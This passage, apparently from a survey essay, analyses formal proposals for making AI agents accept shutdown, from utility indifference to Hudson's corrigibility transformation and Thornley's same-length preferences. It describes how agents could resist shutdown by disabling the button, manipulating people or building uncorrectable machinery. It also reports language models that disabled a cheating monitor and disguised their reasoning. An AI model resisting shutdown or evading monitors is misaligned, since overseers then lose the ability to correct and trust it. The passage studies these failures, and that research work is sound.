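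His first remedy is to shield the agent's computer so that no device can read the reward function. His second is to change the forecasts so that the hypothetical agents have the same full reward function as the actual agent but act on only part of it. A device then reads the same reward function in the forecast as in reality. This second change leaves only the first assumption, that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, both in reality and in the forecasts.

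Hudson objects that Holtman's approach has problems when the agent's world model includes the agent itself or the shutdown signals. The objection isn't quite fair to this construction, which does place the reward function inside the world. But an agent that knows its goals are part of the world can look for ways to exploit forecasts about them, as the sabotage device shows. Holtman also reports that in later work he found an agent that provably meets all his requirements but may still lobby for other reasons.

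## Can an agent be made to ignore its influence on the shutdown button?

Utility indifference compensates an agent for whatever it would lose if someone pressed the button. In 2016, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed an objective that needs no compensation. Olah had the idea, and Taylor helped him formalize it. The agent pursues its goal as usual, but when it compares actions, it ignores any effect they would have through the button. The approach also applies to things other than buttons. For example, if a program determines how much reward an agent receives, an agent that ignores its influence on the program's code has no reason to rewrite that code.

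The agent still needs a probability that the button will be pressed, because that probability determines how much shutting down is worth. Olah and Taylor calculate it from the probabilities the agent assigns to its own actions, which makes the objective explicitly circular.

### The definition

Let *A* be the agent's act, *B* the state of the button and *C* the final outcome. Let *d* be a list of the probabilities with which the agent takes each act, and *d′* another list that it might adopt instead. It scores *d′* as follows:

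1. Draw an act *A* from *d*, and work out what state *B* it would leave the button in.
2. Discard *A*, and draw a separate act *A′* from *d′*.
3. Suppose that the agent does *A′* while something outside the world sets the button to *B*, and work out the outcome *C*.
4. Average the utility *U(C)* over all these draws.

The result is

*v_d(d′) = E[U(C)]*, with *C* drawn from *P(C | do(A′), do(B))*.

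A list *d* is optimal if no other list scores higher when *d* is still used to determine the state of the button. The agent's prediction of its own behavior is therefore *d*, and an optimal *d* is an equilibrium choice. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an optimal list exists, because the score varies continuously with *d* and any mix of two best lists is also best.

In a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, Taylor explains why the third step sets the button from outside. Suppose an agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material at random and can make one object from each unit. It wants paperclips if the button is up and staples if it is down, and gives each case a weight of one half. If it judged its plans only by its average output in each case, it could press the button exactly when it received 10 units. It would then average 5 paperclips with the button up and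 10 staples with it down, for a score of 7.5, even though it makes only 5.5 objects on average. Building an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed tails exploited the same mistake. If something else sets the button, the agent can't assign large draws to one case and small draws to the other, so the score stays at 5.5.

### Four acts and no pure solution

Olah and Taylor illustrate the objective with a game in which the agent chooses among four actions. In the version below, people press the button if they see the agent make ten paperclips. Tampering with the button takes effort, so it halves what the agent can achieve.

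| Act | Where it leaves the button | Utility if the button is up | Utility if it is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down immediately | Up | 0 | 10 |
| Presses the button, then shuts down | Down | 0 | 5 |
| Makes ten paperclips | Down | 10 | 0 |
| Disables the button, then makes five paperclips | Up | 5 | 0 |

No pure action is optimal. If the agent is certain to shut down immediately or to disable the button, the button stays up, and making ten paperclips scores best. If it is certain to press the button or to make ten paperclips, the button goes down, and shutting down immediately scores best.

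Let *q* be the probability that the button goes down. Shutting down immediately is worth 10*q*, and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − *q*). Each is always at least as good as the corresponding act that tampers with the button. The two options are equally good at *q* = 1/2, so the only solution is for the agent to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips the other half, never tampering with the button.

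An agent with a reflective oracle can find this mix. To compare making paperclips with shutting down, it uses a helper program that runs a second copy of the agent. The helper works out the button position that would result from the copy's act, then scores both acts with the button in that position. With the utilities divided by 10, the helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. The agent makes paperclips if the oracle answers that this probability is above 1/2. As with the contrary program, any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer at random, with even odds. To choose among all four acts, the agent can compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. This takes only a few queries, so a program that finds Nash equilibria could replace the oracle.

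### A score the agent never earns

The agent scores its mix of shutting down and making paperclips at 5 because it draws its act and the state of the button separately. Half the time, the draw pairs shutting down with a pressed button or making paperclips with an unpressed one, and each of these outcomes is worth 10. In fact, the button is never pressed when the agent shuts down and always pressed when it makes paperclips, so it gets 0 every time.

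The value *q* = 1/2 is correct because the button goes down half the time, but it doesn't measure how often the button goes down *after each act*. For the diner, *u(a, q)* was the utility she would get if her expectation was correct, whereas for this agent it is the utility it would get if its act had no effect on the button. An accurate self-prediction can therefore still lead to a score that is far too high. The man in Damascus who tosses a coin that Death can foresee makes the same mistake when he values the toss at 500.

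The agent gives up real utility, as its designers intend. Pressing or disabling the button would actually earn 5, so an ordinary maximizer would do one or the other.

This protection depends on the agent holding *q* fixed while it compares its acts. An agent following functional decision theory might instead let *q* vary with its choice. Pressing the button every time would then make *q* equal to 1 and score 5, the same as the mix. If pressing it and then shutting down were worth 6 instead of 5, the agent would follow the commitment optimum and press the button every time, which is the behavior the objective was supposed to prevent.

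### An agent that can watch the button

In the game with four acts, the agent can't wait to see whether anyone presses the button, but Olah and Taylor also describe a ten-step game in which it can. At each step, the agent makes a paperclip, shuts down for good, presses the button or destroys it. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless it has destroyed the button. If the button stays up throughout, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If the button goes down, its utility is the number of steps it spends shut down.

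The first solution treated the agent as if it would follow a fixed plan. Making *n* paperclips and then shutting down would be worth

*n(1 − q) + (10 − n)q*,

which is 5 for every *n* when *q* is 1/2. Any mix that reached eight paperclips half the time therefore seemed to work, such as making seven half the time and ten the other half.

But a better plan came up in the discussion of the proposal. The agent makes eight paperclips and then looks at the button. If the button is down, the agent shuts down for the last two steps, and if it is up, the agent makes two more paperclips. This plan is worth 2 with the button down and 10 with it up, which averages 6 at *q* = 1/2, so the supposed solutions were not optimal.

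In general, the new plan is worth 10 − 8*q*, while shutting down immediately is worth 10*q*. They are equal at *q* = 5/9, where every other plan is worse. The agent therefore starts making paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately. It scores this mix at 50/9, or about 5.6, but the real average is only 10/9, or about 1.1. Whenever it makes eight paperclips, people press the button, and it spends only the remaining two steps shut down.

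The corrected agent does at least obey the button, unlike an agent that makes ten paperclips regardless. But it does much worse because it ignores its influence on the button. It could have earned 7 without touching the button by making seven paperclips and stopping, but the only advantage of stopping at seven is that nobody then presses the button, and the agent isn't allowed to count that.

### Ignoring warning signs

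An agent that ignores its own influence on the button also ignores evidence about whether someone is going to press it. In an example from one participant in the discussion, the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and the other combinations are worth nothing.

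The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But the agent supposes that something else sets the button, with a 50% chance of each state, so it treats the coin as uninformative. It values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1, so it always makes a paperclip, earning 3 on heads and nothing on tails.

Another participant replied that the designers had asked for this, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore effects that go through the button. The reply is correct about the definition but leaves a practical problem. People might start reaching for the button several steps before they press it, or lightning might strike the agent and make a shutdown likely. A useful agent would treat such signs as a reason to start shutting down safely, without trying to influence whether they appear.

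An obvious change is to let the agent update the button's probability when it sees the coin. A commenter on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* explains why the agent might not keep this change. Before the toss, the agent still treats the button as independent of the coin, so it values making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails at 1.25, and always making a paperclip at 1.5. If it can rewrite itself before the toss, it will therefore remove its tendency to learn from the coin. The participants in the 2016 discussion didn't find a version that heeded warning signs and would leave itself unchanged.

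### Choosing the button's probability in advance

The circularity disappears if someone other than the agent supplies the probability that the button is pressed. In the same note, Armstrong suggests calculating it from a separate, preset list of probabilities for the agent's acts, which the agent doesn't optimize. In the game with four acts, the agent would then make paperclips if the preset *q* was below 1/2 and shut down if it was above. But the preset list may not match what the agent does. For example, if the list assumes random acts that would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent will assign zero probability to a press and won't check for one.

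A month later, Taylor (2016) described a physical version in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A hidden mechanism has a tiny chance of holding the button up and an equal chance of pushing it down, and otherwise does nothing. The agent cares only about the worlds in which the mechanism acts, where the agent can't affect the button. Its designers choose how much weight to give the worlds where the button is pressed and those where it isn't. If they set the weight on the pressed worlds to the actual probability that the button is pressed, they recover Olah and Taylor's fixed point. If they make that weight almost zero, they get a variant of utility indifference.

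Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the version with fixed weights causal indifference, and point out that it gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. With equal weights on the building site, for example, machinery that obeys the button averages 6 and machinery that ignores it averages −493.5, so the agent builds machinery that obeys. If the weight has to match the actual chance of a press, the agent builds obedient machinery only when that chance is above about 0.1%. Fixed weights therefore seem better suited to this problem than the fixed point, even though they don't reflect how likely a press is. But Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

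Taylor's two problems affect both versions. One is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose a person is already leaning on the button. With equal weights, the agent would take any bet at better than even odds that the button will stay up, because it treats the button as unrelated to the person's hand.

The other problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out to her, is more dangerous. In some of the worlds the agent cares about, the button doesn't move when people try to press it. They might then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, which would interfere with its normal work. So although the agent doesn't care about the button, it has a reason to prevent these attempts, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. Taylor traced both problems to the agent's disregard for nearly everything that is likely to happen, and was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid them.

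### Paying an agent by its own report

Armstrong also made an agent's utility depend on its forecast by having the agent write the forecast down. The researcher Paul Christiano had asked whether an agent could print the expected value of the utility it was maximizing. Armstrong's first answer, in *AI printing the utility value it's maximising*, led to a simpler function that he found very peculiar.

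Let *u* be an ordinary utility that is never negative, and let *r* be a number that the agent reports at a set time. Nobody else sees the report. The agent's full utility is

*u# = −r² + 2ru*.

Suppose that when the agent reports, it expects *u* to be *m* on average. A report of *r* then has an expected utility of −*r*² + 2*rm*. The derivative with respect to *r* is −2*r* + 2*m*, which is zero when *r* = *m*, and the second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum. The agent therefore does best to report its honest expectation, which gives it an expected utility of *m*².

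After the report, *r* is fixed, so the term −*r*² no longer affects the agent's choices. Unless the agent reported zero, 2*r* multiplies *u* by a positive number, so the agent maximizes *u*. Before the report, it maximizes the average of *m*², which equals the square of *m*'s average plus *m*'s variance. It therefore has an incentive to make *u* high and to learn things that will move its estimate *m* a long way in either direction.

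Armstrong compares three options, which an agent would rank differently if it maximized *u*, *u*² or *u#*.

| Option | Average *u* | Average *u*² | Average *u#* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* is certain to be 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49% chance that *u* is 2, otherwise 0; the agent doesn't know which when it reports | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| 48% chance that *u* is 2, otherwise 0; the agent knows which when it reports | 0.96 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

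The agent with *u#* chooses the last option, although that option has the lowest average *u*. The agent would still prefer it to a guaranteed *u* of 1 if the chance of getting 2 fell to 26%, which would cut the option's average *u* to 0.52.

The formula doesn't refer to the agent's beliefs, but it makes the agent care about what it will believe later. In *True answers from AI*, Armstrong says he prefers utilities that depend on an output because of a worry about his earlier designs. Those agents had objectives that referred directly to their internal probability estimates, and he worried that such objectives would not survive if the agents improved themselves.

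Any positive report leaves the agent with the same goal, so the forecast isn't circular. The agent can work out how it will act after reporting, calculate *m* from that, and report *m*. But if people read the report and responded to it, *m* could depend on *r*. Armstrong's remedy in *True answers from AI* is a random process that occasionally erases the report before anyone reads it. The agent's reward counts only when this happens, so it reports what it would expect if the report went unread. People usually read it, and their response may make the estimate wrong.

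Armstrong calls *u#* a very peculiar form of corrigibility because the agent passes smoothly from one goal to another without compensation. It has no reason to resist the change, since a single utility function produces both goals. But the change comes at a time fixed in advance, and people can't use it to stop the agent or to give it a goal they chose later. The agent would also have a reason to postpone the report if it could, because waiting might tell it more about *u*.

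## Do newer corrigibility proposals avoid the circularity?

Utility indifference and the fixed-point objective both include a forecast of the agent's behavior in its utility function, and both are meant to keep the agent from exploiting that forecast. Several newer proposals aim to separate the forecast from the choice it might distort. To judge whether one succeeds, you need to know what the agent must predict about itself, whether that prediction changes the agent's goal, and what happens if the prediction is wrong.

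### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into one that people can change. The example is a robot in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles. To reach its target, the robot must cross a tile that may send it a shutdown request, but a button off to one side disables these requests. If the robot can't refuse requests, it presses the button first. If it earns a reward for shutting down, it waits at the tile until a request arrives.

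Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button costs 1, and a robot that goes straight there and obeys any request gets 2 on average. The transformation then has four parts:

1. The designers let the robot refuse requests at no cost. The button is now pointless, because going straight there and refusing is worth 10, while the detour is worth 9.
2. For each act, the robot forecasts how well it would do by its original goal if it refused any request and kept pursuing that goal afterwards.
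3. It receives this forecast as its reward as soon as it picks the act, whether it chooses to refuse or to accept. Choosing to accept adds a small bonus, here 1.
4. It cares only about the reward for its present choice, not about later rewards.

| Act | Worth by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses | 10 | 10 |
| Presses the button first, refuses | 9 | 9 |
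| Goes straight there, accepts | 2 | 11 |
| Presses the button first, accepts | 9 | 10 |

The robot therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, even if no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

The fourth part makes the agent myopic. An agent that added up its future rewards would have an incentive to stay switched on so that it could keep receiving them. A myopic robot's behavior still takes the long run into account, because the forecast covers it. But myopia isn't enough on its own. If pressing the button had the highest forecast, a myopic robot would press it to collect the reward, so the designers first have to ensure that refusing doesn't reduce the reward.

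Hudson's agent has to predict what it would do later if it still had its original goal. This forecast includes neither its present choice nor its willingness to accept, so the agent can work backward in the ordinary way. The forecast also avoids the trap of the coin and the arm, because the agent imagines the arm pressing the button and itself refusing, rather than supposing that the button stays unpressed. The coin would still be tails, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

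The circularity can return if other people respond to the agent's goal as well as to its acts. Hudson's performance results assume that they don't. Hudson notes that if they do, a different goal may be better for the agent to have, even by the standards of its current goal. Newcomb's predictor creates the same difficulty.

### What the transformation guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through approved channels never took effect. The transformation produces such a goal from any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. The proof is that the reward depends on a forecast in which the agent refuses updates, and that forecast is the same whether or not real updates take effect.

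Until the first request arrives, the transformed agent also achieves the original goal as well as an agent free to refuse requests would, and no other corrigible goal would do better. People can also interrupt it in the middle of an act. Hudson proves that when an agent has a rich enough set of possible acts, only a goal that rewards the choice itself, rather than its consequences, can have this property. Because the reward is given before the act, an agent that has mistakenly come to value the reward itself would also be too late to gain anything by tampering with it.

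The definition covers attempts to avoid an update but not preparation for one. The agent rates every act as though it will refuse a shutdown request, so it may start a job that would be dangerous to abandon halfway, even if a request is almost certain. Holtman's car-factory agent had a similar fault. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do serious damage before anyone sends a request, or block a shutdown by accident.

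An extension covers any agents that the agent creates. The agent can refuse updates to them without penalty too, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. It also receives a penalty, larger than the whole range of its forecasts, for creating an agent that is uncorrectable or that might create an uncorrectable one. This penalty would easily reverse the choice of unstoppable machinery on the building site. But Hudson assumes that the designers have a list of the acts that create uncorrectable agents. For the near future, Hudson suggests approximating the list with acts that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

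### Can it learn about refusals that never happen?

The agent has to forecast what happens when it refuses, but the more successfully designers train it to accept, the fewer examples of refusal it has to learn from. Hudson's practical version is a neural network with an actor that chooses acts and a critic that forecasts their results. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same consequences, so the critic can learn about both from either one. For cases where a request does arrive, Hudson suggests that the agent's choice to accept should sometimes have no effect during training, so that the critic can learn what happens when the agent carries on.

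This seems workable in a simulation, but outside one the critic must also accurately predict how people would react to a refusal. Suppose a request is 90% likely on the direct route, and the critic predicts that people would respond to half of all refusals by cutting the power, leaving the robot with 2. Its forecast for the direct route falls to 6.4, so the robot goes back to pressing the button, which is still worth 9. If the prediction is right, refusing was always risky, but if it is wrong, a robot that always accepts requests won't get the evidence to correct it. Such an error leads to resistance, so people who want to be able to stop the agent must first convince it that they would respect a refusal.

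A critic trained to be accurate might also skew its forecasts so that the actor picks actions whose results are easy to predict. Traders can distort a decision market similarly. Hudson proposes putting two critics in a zero-sum competition, so that neither benefits from a more predictable action.

### How the transformed agents behaved

In Hudson's first experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which would shut it down with 90% probability. One was an approved shutdown channel, which the agent could choose to ignore, and the other was not. Each had its own disabling button. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved tile and obey the other. Hudson trained each design 64 times, and these are the results when both tiles were active at the start:

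| Design | Accepted the approved shutdown | Refused it | Disabled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

Requests came only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. When the approved tile was switched off from the start, the transformed agent reached its target every time.

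In another gridworld, agents picked fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates, while transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruits instead of 7.8, and they also picked about a third less ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but where it was scarce, agents trained with that reward accepted only 74% of updates.

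The August 2026 version of the paper adds a test on three language models. The models had to cheat to pass their programming tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their written reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the prompt gave them a command that disabled the monitor, they used it 73% of the time. When the prompt also described the transformed goal, they used the command 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

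This is weaker evidence than the gridworlds provide. The prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so the fall from 73% to 1% mostly shows that they followed an instruction. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, since the prompt didn't forbid it. A model that reasons as if the monitor will be off has no reason to disguise its thinking.

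### Comparing only lives of the same length

Utility indifference is meant to make being shut down exactly as good for an agent as continuing to run. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this kind of balance a knife edge, because the slightest improvement to either option gives the agent a reason to prefer it. He would rather train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life is everything that happens up to shutdown. These agents would have no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, however good or bad either might be.

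Thornley says an agent has a preference between two options if it always chooses the same one, and no preference if it chooses at random. He compares this to a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. It is possible to choose this way, but utilities can't represent the choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavors, whose utilities differ.

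Most real choices are gambles over several lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts roughly as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you died. In this example, blocking the shutdown button costs 1:

| | Worth if shutdown comes early | Worth if it comes late | Chance that it comes late |
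|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Blocks the button | 2 | 9 | 99% |

An ordinary agent would block the button because that raises its average from 6.5 to about 8.9. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because doing so is better by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late. It never compares the 3 with the 10, so it doesn't need a correction to make them equal.

The agent still has to predict what it would achieve in a life of each length, and therefore how it would act later. Those predictions don't change its utilities, so there is no circularity. But its behavior depends heavily on how it ignores the probabilities of those lengths. If it averages only over the cases in which its life has a given length, it could build an arm that shuts it down whenever a coin lands tails, so that all its long lives begin with heads. An agent that was certain it couldn't affect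 its own shutdown would have no reason to build the arm.

The agent also has to predict whether it will keep to its plans. It might swap a good long life for a short one, then the short one for a worse long life. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse life than it started with. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets options that are no longer available affect what the agent prefers now. Thornley replies that designers only need resolute choice to be possible. That is a fair reply, but an agent that doubted that it would stick to its plans might decide to acquire preferences between lives of different lengths, which could give it a reason to resist shutdown.

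### Training an agent to choose at random

The training method puts the agent in an opposing case. Its reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), gives less reward when the agent repeats a length it has already chosen, and the agent can't see or remember its earlier choices. Suppose it plays two games, each worth 1, and loses 0.1 if both have the same length. Always choosing the long game scores 1.9. Choosing long or short with equal probability averages 1.95, the most it can get without a memory. So it learns a mixed action without having to predict its own behavior.

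The researchers give the agent two scores. Neutrality is

*−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)*,

where *P(l)* is the probability that the agent's life has length *l*. With two possible lengths, it is 1 for even odds and 0 for certainty. Usefulness measures how many coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could expect to collect in a life of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents in gridworlds with this reward. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, which the researchers describe as initial evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents.

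*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On gridworlds reserved for testing, the networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinarily trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also tested the language models on a kind of choice they hadn't trained on, whether to pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts, and afterward it almost never was. A fully neutral agent would never pay, so the models became only partly neutral.

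Thorstad objects that an agent made safe in this way gives up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step life, or press a button to extend its life to five steps and collect two. A neutral agent extends its life only half the time, and it would do the same if the longer life offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who argues that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely, and the agent similarly overlooks its effect on how long it lives.

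Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score differs from the number of coins collected. The agent should also choose at random less often outside gridworlds, because Thornley counts two gambles as having the same length if they give some chance to exactly the same lengths, and in practice almost any act leaves some chance of almost any length. The agent would then have a definite preference, but it still wouldn't give up anything to gain more time. This limitation is hard to avoid, since an agent that would give something up for valuable extra time would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

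Hudson instead objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose one act is worth 3 if the shutdown works and 5 if it fails, while another is worth 2 if it works and 50 if it fails. If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it takes the second act, even if shutdowns fail only once in a million times. This follows from Thornley's main idea, because an agent that gave less weight to unlikely lengths would care how likely each length was.

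### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps ordinary utilities but gives the agent five of them, weighted so that it won't give up its safety values for success at its task. The weights in this table are illustrative but satisfy Nayebi's conditions, assuming that the task score stays between −1 and 1 and that any side effect lowers the caution score by at least half a point.

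| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for shutting itself down | 10 |
| Access to the off switch | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it tells people is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Caution | Minus its average effect on a set of other measures | 5 |
| Task | How well the work goes | 1 |

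An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points on deference. It could gain at most 19 points on truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it waits for approval.

When there is only one step, the agent doesn't have to predict its own conduct. To score its effect on the switch and on the other measures, it compares what it expects after its action with what it would expect if it did nothing. One of those other measures is the probability that someone could shut the agent down soon, assuming the agent does nothing in the meantime. Another is whether the agent's values remain intact, which makes its future self part of its objective, but only as a fact about the world that its action might change.

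Nayebi also proves a limit on the harm that errors can do. With these weights, if the agent's estimate of its total score is always within 0.01 of the true value, and its planning is within 0.01 of the best possible, then the chance that it acts without approval, lies or causes a side effect is at most 16%. Larger gaps between the weights would lower that limit.

Over many steps, the agent might give up some deference now for a larger gain later. Nayebi's theorem excludes this by assuming that the safety margins are larger than any possible value of the later steps. Because of the ranking, this assumption can hold only if each step's rewards count for less than a tenth as much as those of the step before. The guarantee therefore requires an agent almost as myopic as Hudson's. Such an agent would be poor at tasks whose benefits come slowly, unless the task score already includes long-run results.

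The agent passes its five values on to any agents it creates. Nayebi proves that if an attacker rewrites those values, no program can always determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Averaging over the goals an agent might come to have

An agent could also serve all the goals it might one day have, weighting each by the probability that it will have that goal. Unlike an indifferent agent, it would have a reason to preserve things it might need if its goals changed. For example, an agent that expected to want staples tomorrow wouldn't use up all its wire on paperclips today.

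The weights are predictions about the agent's future self, and its behavior can affect them. If the agent takes that effect into account, then, like the hedonistic chess program, it has a reason to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. If it holds the weights fixed while it chooses, and the weights must also be correct, it has the same kind of circular objective as Olah and Taylor's agent.

Suppose people let the agent keep whichever goal it is already working toward. Making only paperclips and making only staples are then both self-consistent, even if people would much rather have one than the other. If people instead switch the agent to whichever goal it is neglecting, neither of these pure actions is self-consistent. Designers could remove the circularity by setting the weights themselves, but if they chose badly, the agent would work toward goals it was never going to have.
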